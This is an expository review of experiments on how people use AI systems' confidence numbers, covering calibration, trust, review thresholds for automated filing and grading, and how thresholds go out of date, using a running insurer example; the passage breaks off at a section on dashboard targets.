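Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made each prediction after seeing eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation. They could then keep it or switch to the prediction of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Half also learned how many times out of ten the classifier was right about similar people.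 These figures were well calibrated.

The participants used the number much as its designers would hope. When the classifier's confidence was above 80%, those who saw the number switched to the classifier's prediction more often than those who didn't. Below 60%, they seemed to switch slightly less often. Without the number, people relied on the classifier about equally at every confidence level. But showing the number didn't significantly change how many final predictions were right.

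Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the classifier 75%, and the classifier was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. Cases that were hard for the classifier were also hard for people, so when its confidence was low, participants had good reason to doubt its answer but no better answer of their own.

A formula shows what a number can add in such a situation. Let *s* be the share of cases at a given confidence level, *a* the AI's accuracy on them, and *h* the person's own accuracy on them. Someone who uses the number perfectly can improve on always accepting the AI's answer by at most

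$$\text{gain} = \sum_{c} s_c \,\max(0,\; h_c - a_c)$$

Suppose an assistant files 1,000 letters, giving 800 of them a confidence of 0.98 and the other 200 a confidence of 0.58. If a clerk would file 90% of those 200 correctly, using the clerk's answers for them raises overall accuracy by 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.58), or 6.4 percentage points. If the clerk would file only 55% correctly, it is better to keep the assistant's answers, so the confidence numbers bring no gain even though they are perfectly calibrated in both cases.

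Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested several ways of displaying an AI's answer to 100 science and engineering students solving visual puzzles. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. The group that also saw a neural network's probability for each option did best, but the differences among the four groups were not statistically significant.

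The researchers also applied a fixed rule to the responses of the group that saw probabilities. The rule took the network's answer if its top probability was more than ten percentage points above the second-highest, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This rule would have scored 69.5%, which suggests that the probabilities contained information the students didn't fully use. The figure comes from only 20 students with ten puzzles each.

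In a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered ten questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. One group of 20 saw the confidence the model had stated for each option. Those numbers were often very high for wrong answers.

| What students saw | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Replaced its wrong answers with the right one | Overall accuracy |
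|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and confidence numbers | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the numbers accepted correct answers 7.5 percentage points less often than students who saw only the answer, and fixed wrong ones 7.5 points more often. They seem to have become more skeptical of all the answers instead of more selective. Because six of the ten answers were correct, this slightly lowered their overall score. They would have scored 60% by accepting every answer.

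### When the number is too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how far an AI's stated confidence was from its actual accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people chose which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group.

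| AI's average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in participants' accuracy | Participants who noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

A ten-point bias in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. The inflated number led people to adopt more wrong suggestions, and the deflated one led them to reject more correct ones. These are the two problems Parasuraman and Riley described.

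Most participants thought the biased numbers were appropriate, which isn't surprising, because a bias of this size is hard to see. If an AI's accuracy is *p* and its confidence is off by *g*, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about

$$n = \frac{4p(1-p)}{g^2}$$

answers with known outcomes. With *p* = 0.7 and *g* = 0.1, that is 84 answers, and the person would have to keep a tally.

In the second experiment, another 126 people were told whether their AI was overconfident or underconfident, and got feedback on every practice photo and a summary of the AI's performance. About three quarters now recognized the bias. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its percentages, and rejected more of its correct suggestions. Their results did not improve significantly. Many people evidently find it hard to accept that an AI's answers can be useful even when its confidence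 numbers are too high.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles and labeled its confidence high, medium or low instead of giving a number. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles the researchers called calibrated and by 2 points on those they called miscalibrated.

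Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual way, applying it to single answers. They count advice as calibrated if it is right and marked high or wrong and marked low, and as miscalibrated if it is right and marked low or wrong and marked high. Any system that is calibrated in the usual sense but isn't perfect will make some confident errors, which this definition would count as miscalibrated. The two sets also contained different puzzles, so some of the 18-point difference may come from difficulty. The experiment does show that people follow the label, since they tended to accept wrong advice marked high and reject right advice marked low.

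Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The gap between calibrated advice (2.21) and miscalibrated advice (2.09) was much smaller. A vendor that watched user ratings would therefore have more reason to raise its confidence numbers than to correct them.

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in the task, but *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment with 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. An image classifier with 81% accuracy gave them suggestions, at first without a probability and later with one. When the probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted the suggestion less than when they saw no probability (by 0.16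 points on a five-point scale), agreed with it less, and took longer to decide. Probabilities of 90% or more had no statistically significant effect on trust or agreement, although the abstract reports a substantial increase in trust.

Clinicians also made worse diagnoses when the number was high. The published drop is 1.5 percentage points, but this is probably a misprint. The table gives a coefficient of −0.015 with a p-value of 0.020 for high numbers and −0.087 with a p-value of 0.675 for low ones, which would make the first estimate over thirty times as precise as the second. If the two coefficients were swapped, both standard errors are about 0.037 and the drop with high numbers is 8.7 points. Fatigue or harder images in the later sessions could also explain part of the change, because every clinician saw the suggestions without numbers first.

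### Better calibration that nobody acts on

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether correcting biased probabilities helps people make decisions, using neural networks that predicted rain and loan repayment. In the first experiment, 150 people said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a chance of rain. In the second, 175 people said how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Some saw the networks' raw probabilities and others saw recalibrated ones. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

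People did not trust the recalibrated networks more or follow their predictions more closely. Each participant saw only 20 cases. By the formula above, noticing an error of nine percentage points would take about 80, so participants had little chance of learning that one version was better. Recalibration can still help people who don't notice it. A person who cancels whenever the chance of rain exceeds 50% makes better decisions with a correct number, even without knowing that it is correct. Nizri and colleagues measured trust and agreement, but not whether people made better decisions.

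Their participants did respond more to a number that was deliberately distorted. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The researchers took γ = 0.71 from a survey of Americans. At that value, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, so they showed more extreme numbers to cancel the effect. In both experiments, participants' actions then correlated more strongly with the predictions than when they saw ordinary calibrated numbers.

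A number adjusted in this way is no longer calibrated, and anyone who reads it literally, such as an auditor, will find it overconfident. Nizri and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerating an AI's confidence improved people's final accuracy. Exaggeration can help if people would otherwise ignore an AI that is better than they are. In the city-photo experiment it did harm, because people who saw inflated numbers adopted more suggestions but were worse at choosing which ones to adopt.

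### Learning to correct a biased number

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can also learn to correct a bias from experience alone, without the help that the city-photo participants needed to notice one. They recruited 200 people online for an experiment that took about nine minutes. In each of 50 trials, participants watched colored dots move for one second, saw an AI's claim about which color had the most dots, along with a confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the AI was right. They were then shown whether their judgment was correct, and earned a cent if it was.

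Looking at the dots didn't help, because there were always equal numbers of each color. There was also no real AI. The researchers counted half the claims as right and drew the confidence numbers from different distributions for right and wrong claims. People could do better than chance only by working out what the numbers meant.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
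|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with the overconfident and underconfident versions as with the standard one. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong claims at first, but 19% in the last ten trials.

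To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that people convert the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the number. Someone who takes the number at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, and someone who ignores it has *w* = 0. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* 0.69, so people read a stated 50% as about 65%.

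After each trial, both values move in proportion to the surprise, which is the difference between the outcome *g* (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and the estimate *v*. For baseline trust, with a learning rate α, the rule is

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha\,(g - v)$$

If the overconfident AI states 90% and is wrong, the surprise is −0.89 for a participant with the average starting values, who had put its chance of being right at about 89%. The learning rate after errors in this condition was 0.46, so *b* falls from 0.60 to about 0.19, and the participant now reads a stated 50% as 55%. Confident errors did most to reduce trust in the overconfident AI. In the underconfident condition, people learned most about how far to trust the AI from low-confidence answers that turned out to be right.

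The reversed version was much harder to learn. It requires a negative *w*, meaning that people treat a high number as a warning. In that group, 44% of participants still judged fewer than about 60% of claims correctly in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in the other groups. These participants' *w* ended near zero, so they had learned to ignore the number but not to reverse it. Those who did learn adjusted their sensitivity about thirty times as fast after the AI's errors.

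### What the learning needed

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can recalibrate AI confidence themselves, designers may be able to tolerate more miscalibration. But their participants had several advantages that a clerk is unlikely to have.

The confidence numbers in the experiment were exceptionally informative. Their distributions for right and wrong claims barely overlapped, and the published settings imply an AUROC of about 0.998 before rounding. The reversed version was equally informative to anyone who knew to flip it. Stated confidence was far less informative in Kumaran's tests of models that answer without reasoning first. People can learn to correct a number that is consistently too high, but practice can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones using a number that doesn't distinguish them.

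Participants also saw many errors, about 25 in 50 trials, because half the claims were wrong. An assistant that files 90% of letters correctly makes 25 errors in 250 letters, and few of those will be the confident errors from which people learn most about overconfidence.

Feedback also arrived immediately on every trial. Some jobs come close to this. A programmer who runs tests on AI-written code learns within seconds whether it passes them. But a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and many patients never have a biopsy. When the insurer's assistant misfiles the policyholder's letter, another department may correct the label without telling the clerk who accepted it. And if clerks only open letters with low confidence numbers, they will rarely discover that a letter with a high number was mislabeled.

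The AI's behavior also stayed the same throughout. A vendor can replace the model or reword the prompt overnight, and a clerk who has learned that 0.92 really means about 0.80 would not know that they had to relearn what the scores mean.

None of these studies counted how many workplaces meet these conditions. Jobs with quick, automatic checks probably come closest, while much office and clinical work lacks prompt and complete feedback. An employer could provide that feedback by having clerks practice on old letters with known labels. The city-photo experiment suggests that such training would help clerks notice a bias but might also make them reject good answers.

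### Explanations also signal confidence

People also judge a language model's confidence from the text that usually surrounds its answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct after reading its explanation. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence was lower, participants' estimates came closer to the model's accuracy.

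Cohen and colleagues saw part of this pattern in an experiment with 27 students who solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left their confidence about the same. Seeing an explanation afterward raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. On the law school questions, however, the model's explanations helped far more than its numbers. A student can check a written argument against the question but has no way to check a bare "95%".

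Readers therefore judge an answer by its text as well as its confidence number. If an assistant writes four fluent paragraphs and then states 60% confidence, the fluency suggests more certainty than the number does, and these experiments don't show which one a reader would follow.

### The AI's confidence rubs off on people

The number can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people made 120 income predictions from census data and rated their confidence in each. They did the first 40 alone, the next 40 alongside a classifier that was right 80% of the time and averaged 80.4% confidence, and the last 40 alone again.

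While they worked with the classifier, their confidence in their own predictions moved about 0.42 standard deviations toward the classifier's confidence. They rated their confidence before seeing the classifier's answer to each question, so they weren't just repeating the number on the screen. Part of the shift remained in the last 40 predictions. It made no significant difference whether the classifier advised them, worked as an equal partner, or made the decisions while they watched.

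Participants' accuracy averaged about 64% and didn't change. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the classifier, so moving their confidence toward the classifier's made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later stages that correlation was practically zero.

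Feedback again made a difference. Participants who learned after every prediction whether they were right shifted their confidence less, and in the last stage it was no longer reliably closer to the classifier's than at the start. No group made all 120 predictions without seeing an AI, so practice may explain some of the rise in confidence.

For the insurer, this could weaken the check that clerks are supposed to provide. A clerk who works for months with an assistant that always reports 0.90 or more may become more confident in their own filing without getting better at it. If the insurer later compares the clerk's confidence with the assistant's to decide whose label to use, the two will no longer be independent.

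### Why the results conflict

Some of these experiments found that confidence numbers help, some found that they have no effect, and some found that they do harm. The systems and the numbers differed widely, and only a minority of the numbers came from language models.

| Study | Participants | Source of the AI's answers | Source of the confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72 online workers | Classifier | Its calibrated probability |
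| Li and colleagues (income) | 270 online workers | Classifier | Its probability |
| Nizri and colleagues | 325 online workers | Neural networks | Raw, recalibrated or adjusted probability |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 clinicians | Image classifier | Its probability |
| Cohen and colleagues (puzzles) | 100 students | Neural network for the group shown probabilities | Its raw probability |
| Cohen and colleagues (law school test) | 80 students | Language model | Verbalized confidence |
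| Fregosi and colleagues | 184 adults | Researchers' script | Labels the researchers chose |
| Li and Steyvers | 200 online participants | Simulation | Numbers the researchers generated |

The clearest explanation for the conflict is whether people know something the AI doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the classifier, but its accuracy fell by only one percentage point and the results stayed the same. An experienced clerk who remembers the policyholder's earlier letter has a real advantage, so a number that correctly shows which letters to check would help that clerk more than it would help an online worker guessing incomes.

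People also accept almost any answer when a task is too hard for them. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had 181 people answer 60 exam questions each, most of them with help from a language model. The researchers had first tried using GPT-3.5's answers from an earlier study, and participants overwhelmingly accepted them. That study had chosen questions on which the model did well in three of the four subjects. The researchers then switched to Mistral 7B, a weaker model, to see more varied behavior. One participant later wrote that when they had no confidence in their own answer, they relied on the AI regardless of its confidence number.

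How people respond to a confidence number also depends on how much they trust the system overall. According to Nizri and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust more than the confidence attached to each prediction did. A clerk who believes the assistant is 99% accurate may not look at the confidence number.

Feedback helps people learn how far to trust a confidence number. Zhang, Kapoor, Nizri, and Li and Steyvers all gave feedback after every case. The photo experiment in which biased numbers clearly did harm included none. Laboratory studies with constant feedback therefore probably overstate how well people would handle poor numbers at work.

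### What an uninformative number does

Kapoor and colleagues came closest to testing an uninformative number. They showed one group of about 20 people a random confidence between 0% and 100% for each of the language model's answers. The number generally did not affect whether these participants agreed with the model. Another group saw numbers from a version of the model trained to estimate its own correctness, and agreed more often when the number was high. Similarly, when Nizri and colleagues paired their adjusted probabilities with random outcomes, people trusted those predictions least and their actions followed them less closely.

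People can learn to ignore a useless confidence number, at least when they find out after every case whether the answer was right. Random numbers are also unusually easy to recognize as useless, because a 7% beside an obviously correct answer looks absurd. The numbers that language models write tend to cluster near the top of the scale, and most of the answers beside them are right anyway, so a clerk could read hundreds before one looked odd.

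An uninformative number is more likely to mislead when it is high and people get no feedback. The starting values in Li and Steyvers' model show that people initially assume high confidence means high accuracy. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, labeling wrong advice "high" confidence persuaded many people to accept it. People in the city-photo experiment adopted more suggestions when the average number was higher, so a constant 0.95 can lead the clerk to check fewer letters overall, even though it can't help them choose which ones to check.

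In other cases the number does no measurable harm, but the study may have been too small to detect any. On the law school questions, students who saw the model's often misplaced confidence scored 1.5 percentage points lower than those who saw only its answers. Each group gave 200 answers. Even if every answer were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −11 to +8 points, so showing the confidence numbers could have lowered scores substantially or raised them somewhat.

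There is also a case in which harm is impossible. Suppose a clerk accepts the assistant's label for a share *q* of letters, those with high numbers, and decides the rest alone. If the number is unrelated to whether either of them is right, the clerk's overall accuracy is

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,h$$

where *a* is the assistant's accuracy and *h* the clerk's. If the two are equally accurate, the number changes nothing. If the clerk would file 97% of letters correctly and the assistant files 90%, a clerk who trusts the number on 80% of letters ends up at 91.4%. That clerk saves a lot of time, but accepting 80% of the labels at random would do the same.

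## How a score decides which answers are checked

In the experiments on displayed confidence numbers, a person saw every answer, but many organizations want the numbers so that people can check fewer answers. The insurer could set a review threshold of 0.90, so that the software files every letter scoring at least that much and sends the rest to a clerk. The clerk never sees the filed letters, so even an excellent clerk can't correct a mistake in one of them.

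*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurance claims that uses a cut-off of this kind, set to 0.7 by default, and flags doubtful claims for manual review. Whether 0.7 is a sensible default depends on how much reviews and errors cost.

### The review rule

Suppose a review costs *c*, an error that gets through costs *L*, and reviewers catch every error. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, letting it pass has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. The insurer should review it when that loss exceeds the cost of the review:

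$$(1-p)\,L > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a misfiled letter costs $500 and a check costs $20, the threshold is 1 − 20/500 = 0.96. If the policyholder's letter has an accurate score of 0.92, the expected loss from not checking it is $40, more than the cost of a check, so a clerk should open it.

The rule is much older than language models. *Removable Defects* (2026) credits it to Chow, who published it in 1957 and 1970. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a version for AI agents. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability is on. With a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

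An organization can also use the rule to work out what error cost its threshold implies. A threshold of 0.7 is right if an error costs about 3.3 times as much as a review. If a review costs $20, an error would have to cost about $67, which seems low for many insurance claims.

### Two ways to lose money

Suppose the insurer's assistant is right 90% of the time but reports 0.98 on every letter. Every score is above the 0.96 threshold, so the clerks review nothing, and the expected loss is 0.10 × $500 = $50 per letter. Reviewing would cost $20 per letter. A manager who ignored the scores and knew only the 90% accuracy rate would have had the clerks review every letter, which is less expensive.

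The table compares this assistant with two from earlier examples. One always reports 0.90, and the other accurately marks 800 of 1,000 letters 0.98 and the remaining 200 letters 0.58.

| Score | Letters reviewed out of 1,000 | Expected cost per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.98, but right 90% of the time | 0 | $50 |
| Always 0.90, and right 90% of the time | 1,000 | $20 |
| 0.98 or 0.58, both accurate | 200 | $12 |

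Correcting the calibration saves $30 per letter, even though the corrected score still doesn't distinguish one letter from another. Adding that distinction saves another $8. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, since scores that are too high let errors through and scores that are too low lead to unnecessary reviews.

Often the insurer can't review as many letters as the rule recommends. Suppose 100 of 1,000 letters are misfiled and the clerks have time for 200. The insurer then sets the threshold so that they receive 200 letters. If the score is uninformative, the clerks catch about 20 errors, the same as if they picked letters at random, and 80 remain. If the 200 letters with the lowest scores contain 70 of the errors, 30 remain. The clerks' time costs $4,000 in both cases, but the remaining errors cost $40,000 in the first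 and $15,000 in the second.

Calibration makes no difference here, because the same 200 letters would still be at the bottom if the vendor subtracted 0.3 from every score. The quality of the ranking affects whether hiring more clerks is worthwhile. With the uninformative score, 10% of the 800 unread letters are wrong, so opening one at random costs $20 and saves $50 on average. With the better score, 3.75% are wrong, and opening one saves $18.75 on average, slightly less than it costs.

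*HARISSA* (2026), on a system for running language models on local devices, reports a test in which passing 8.7% of medical questions to a person removed 32% of the wrong answers. That is nearly four times as many as random selection would remove, compared with 3.5 times in the insurer's example. *System Switch* (2026), however, describes a test in which fast models' least confident decisions went to a slower reasoning model. For the two models that were most accurate without training on the task, this worked no better than passing on decisions at random.

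### Grading mathematics conversations

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) reports a detailed test from Khan Academy, an online education organization that uses AI to assess how well students explain their mathematics. Burleigh tested whether a small, cheap model could do most of the grading and pass uncertain decisions to a larger model instead of a person.

The test used 1,200 conversations between high-school students and a chatbot about four mathematics problems. For each of 2,100 decisions, three experts judged whether the student had met a criterion, and the majority view counted as correct. The small model made the same judgment and stated the probability, from 0 to 100, that it was right. If that probability was below the threshold, the larger model's judgment replaced the small model's. All the models graded everything in advance, so Burleigh could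 try every threshold from 1 to 99.

Students failed to meet the criterion in 75% of the decisions, so a grader that always said "not met" would be 75% accurate. Burleigh therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement with the experts and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. The grader that always said "not met" would have a kappa of 0.

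| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano, then GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of small and large model | 91.7%, 92.9% | 88.2%, 91.0% | 89.5%, 92.5% |
| AUROC of the small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Chosen threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Decisions passed to the large model | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa of small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
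| Kappa of the pair | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa of large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Saving compared with large model alone | 76% | 49% | 81% |

The Claude pair came close to the large model's agreement with the experts at about a quarter of the cost. But the small Claude model was already good, and passing 7% of its decisions to the large one closed only about half of the small gap between them. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so nearly half of its decisions went to the expensive model. The GPT pair almost matched its larger model but saved less.

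Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values in 2,100 decisions, so there were few places to put a threshold. Burleigh concludes that the Gemini pair couldn't close the gap, because its loss of kappa was statistically significant while the other two pairs' losses weren't. That is weak evidence of a difference between the pairs, since the estimated loss was 0.026 for Gemini and 0.017 for Claude, with overlapping intervals. The three values did carry some information. The small Gemini model's kappa was 0.828 on the decisions it kept and 0.250 on those it passed to the larger model.

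### Invoices and clinical audits

Tests on business documents gave worse results for the models' own numbers. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC had two models read values such as dates and totals from invoices and advertising order forms. They measured what share of the values the software could approve if at most 10% of the approved ones could be wrong. With stated confidence or consistency scores, it could approve between 0.1% and 7.0%. The researchers then trained a separate score on signs such as whether the print was legible, the value was in its usual place on the page, and the other model had read the same thing. With this score, the software could approve 49% to 72%.

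Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, reports a similar contrast for 267 invoice values that GPT-4o had read, 73% of them correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, both stated confidence and token probability passed every value, partly because that threshold is far too low for scores that cluster near the top of the scale. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.692, so a higher threshold would have caught some errors. A trained score passed 80% of the values with 99.1% accuracy, but the test was small, and this figure reflects only about two errors in 214 values.

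Stated confidence worked better for grading than for invoices. Kumar argues that mistakes on invoices often come from bad scans, which a model can misread with complete confidence. A student's vague explanation is easier to recognize as a hard case. The choice of model also matters, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two models in the OCBC test, had the weakest confidence numbers in Burleigh's test.

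*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports a test of a small open model on 10,705 questions, almost all about short passages. The model answered 81% correctly. Its stated confidence was well calibrated, with a calibration error of only 0.07, but no threshold selected a group of answers that was 90% accurate. A score computed from the model's internal values was less well calibrated, with an error of 0.22, but the right threshold selected 62.1% of the answers, and 95% of those were correct.

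Models with nearly the same accuracy can also require different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability with human help required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

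### Errors that review doesn't fix

The review rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *r*, a review saves *r*(1 − *p*)*L* on average, and the threshold becomes

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{r\,L}$$

If the insurer's clerks notice half of the misfiled letters, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.92. When reviewers catch fewer errors, fewer answers are worth reviewing, even though more errors get through.

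Low-scoring answers also tend to be hard for the reviewer. In Burleigh's study, the small Claude model was less confident where the human experts had disagreed. On the 139 decisions it passed to the larger model, its kappa was 0.211, and the larger model's was still only 0.471.

A field experiment at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao shows that timing matters too. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 11,069 customer chats that an AI system handled under human supervision in August 2024. A monitoring algorithm, rather than a confidence number, determined when supervisors stepped in. When they stepped in because the question was beyond the AI's abilities, customers were as satisfied as with a fully human service, although the chats took 19% longer. When they stepped in because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points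 lower on a five-point scale, more customers had to get in touch again, and the supervisors put less effort into the chats. Correcting the answer at that point couldn't undo the customer's bad experience.

### A fall in overrides without any clinicians

Hospitals often judge decision-support software by its override rate, the share of its suggestions that clinicians reject. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a framework based on confidence and transparency cut this rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, although no clinician accepted or rejected anything in the study. The paper concludes that such frameworks can promote clinicians' acceptance of AI diagnoses.

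The researchers had a language model, Qwen 2.5, propose diagnoses for 6,689 cardiovascular cases from old hospital records. A formula then scored each diagnosis:

$$S = w_c\,S_{\text{confidence}} + w_s\,S_{\text{similarity}} + w_l\,S_{\text{length}}$$

The first term is the model's stated confidence, the second is how closely the diagnosis resembles the one in the patient's record, and the third is higher for diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The researchers counted a diagnosis as overridden if the total was below a threshold. The 87.64% comes from earlier versions of the same system, before the researchers adjusted the weights and thresholds and refined the model.

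The override rate was 99.3% for diagnoses with a stated confidence of 70% to 79%, but 1.7% for those at 90% or more. Most of this difference follows from the formula, which usually gives confidence the largest weight. The formula's similarity term requires the recorded diagnosis, so a hospital couldn't use the formula on a new patient.

The formula can accept a diagnosis that is probably wrong. When the model rates its own explanation as highly transparent, the weights are 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity to the recorded diagnosis and 0.2 for length, and the threshold is 0.55. If the model states the highest possible confidence in a diagnosis of suitable length, but the similarity is only 0.1, the score is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.73, well above the threshold. Yu and colleagues say they penalized wrong acceptances more heavily than overrides when they set the thresholds, and they plan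 to compare the results with real physicians' decisions. Their published results don't show how many accepted diagnoses were wrong.

Even with real clinicians, a lower override rate could mean better decisions or just more agreement. Inflated confidence could lower the rate, as the city-photo experiment suggests. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 suggestions at each of two hospitals, 300 of them wrong, and clinicians at each hospital override 333. At the first hospital, they reject all 300 wrong suggestions and 33 right ones. At the second, they reject suggestions at random, so about 200 wrong ones get through. The override rate is 33.3% at both. To tell the difference, a hospital has to count overrides separately for right and wrong suggestions.

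### How a threshold goes out of date

A threshold is only valid for the score it was tested on. In the test on injury notes by Circo, the same model classified the same 500 notes, and Circo recorded both its stated confidence and its token probability. From the published accuracy in each band, it is possible to work out roughly what a threshold of 0.9 would do with each score:

| | Stated confidence | Token probability |
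|---|---|---|
| Notes above 0.9, which pass | 239 | 434 |
| Errors among them | about 5 | about 35 |
| Notes at 0.9 or below, which a person reviews | 261 | 66 |
| Errors among them | about 61 | about 31 |

If a vendor switched from stated confidence to token probability and kept the same threshold, about seven times as many errors would pass unchecked. The company's managers might be pleased, because review would fall by three quarters.

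Replacing the model can have the same effect. The best thresholds in Burleigh's study were 0.77, 0.80 and 0.99. A school that switched from the small Claude model to the small Gemini model but kept 0.77 would probably pass on almost nothing. A new prompt can also shift the scores.

Some systems have no numerical threshold and let the model decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and told them how accurate they could expect to be on each kind of case. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would ask for help half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. Two other models had estimates above 100%, meaning they asked for help more than half the time even when their expected accuracy was close to 100%. An organization that switches models in such a system therefore also changes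 its review policy, perhaps without noticing.

A change in the cases can let more errors through and give clerks more to check, even if the software stays the same. In the insurer example, the 200 lowest-scoring letters contain 70 of the 100 errors, so the threshold passes 30% of the wrong labels and about 86% of the right ones. A flood could then bring in handwritten letters, raising the number of wrong labels to 300 in every 1,000. If the score separates right from wrong labels as well as before, 90 wrong labels and about 599 right ones pass. The error rate among passed letters rises from 3.75% to about 13%, and the clerks, who have time for 200 letters, receive 311.

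Alves and Vermeersch observed a similar decline when they applied their best score to six new sets of questions, on which the model's accuracy was 65% instead of 81%. With the threshold unchanged, accuracy among the answers that passed fell from 95% to 88%. A new threshold could restore 95%, but then only 20.7% of the answers passed, compared with 62.1% before. The harder questions caused part of the decline, and a weaker score may also have contributed, but their data can't separate the two effects.

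The threshold should also change when costs do. If a new regulation raised the cost of a misfiled letter from $500 to $2,000, the insurer's threshold would rise from 0.96 to 0.99, even if the assistant worked exactly as before.

To detect changes in the cases, Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also check some high-confidence answers.

### When the share above the threshold becomes a target

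A manager can see the share of answers above the threshold on a dashboard, but can learn the error rate among those answers only if someone checks them. The share is also easy to link to savings, which makes it a tempting way to judge staff or vendors.

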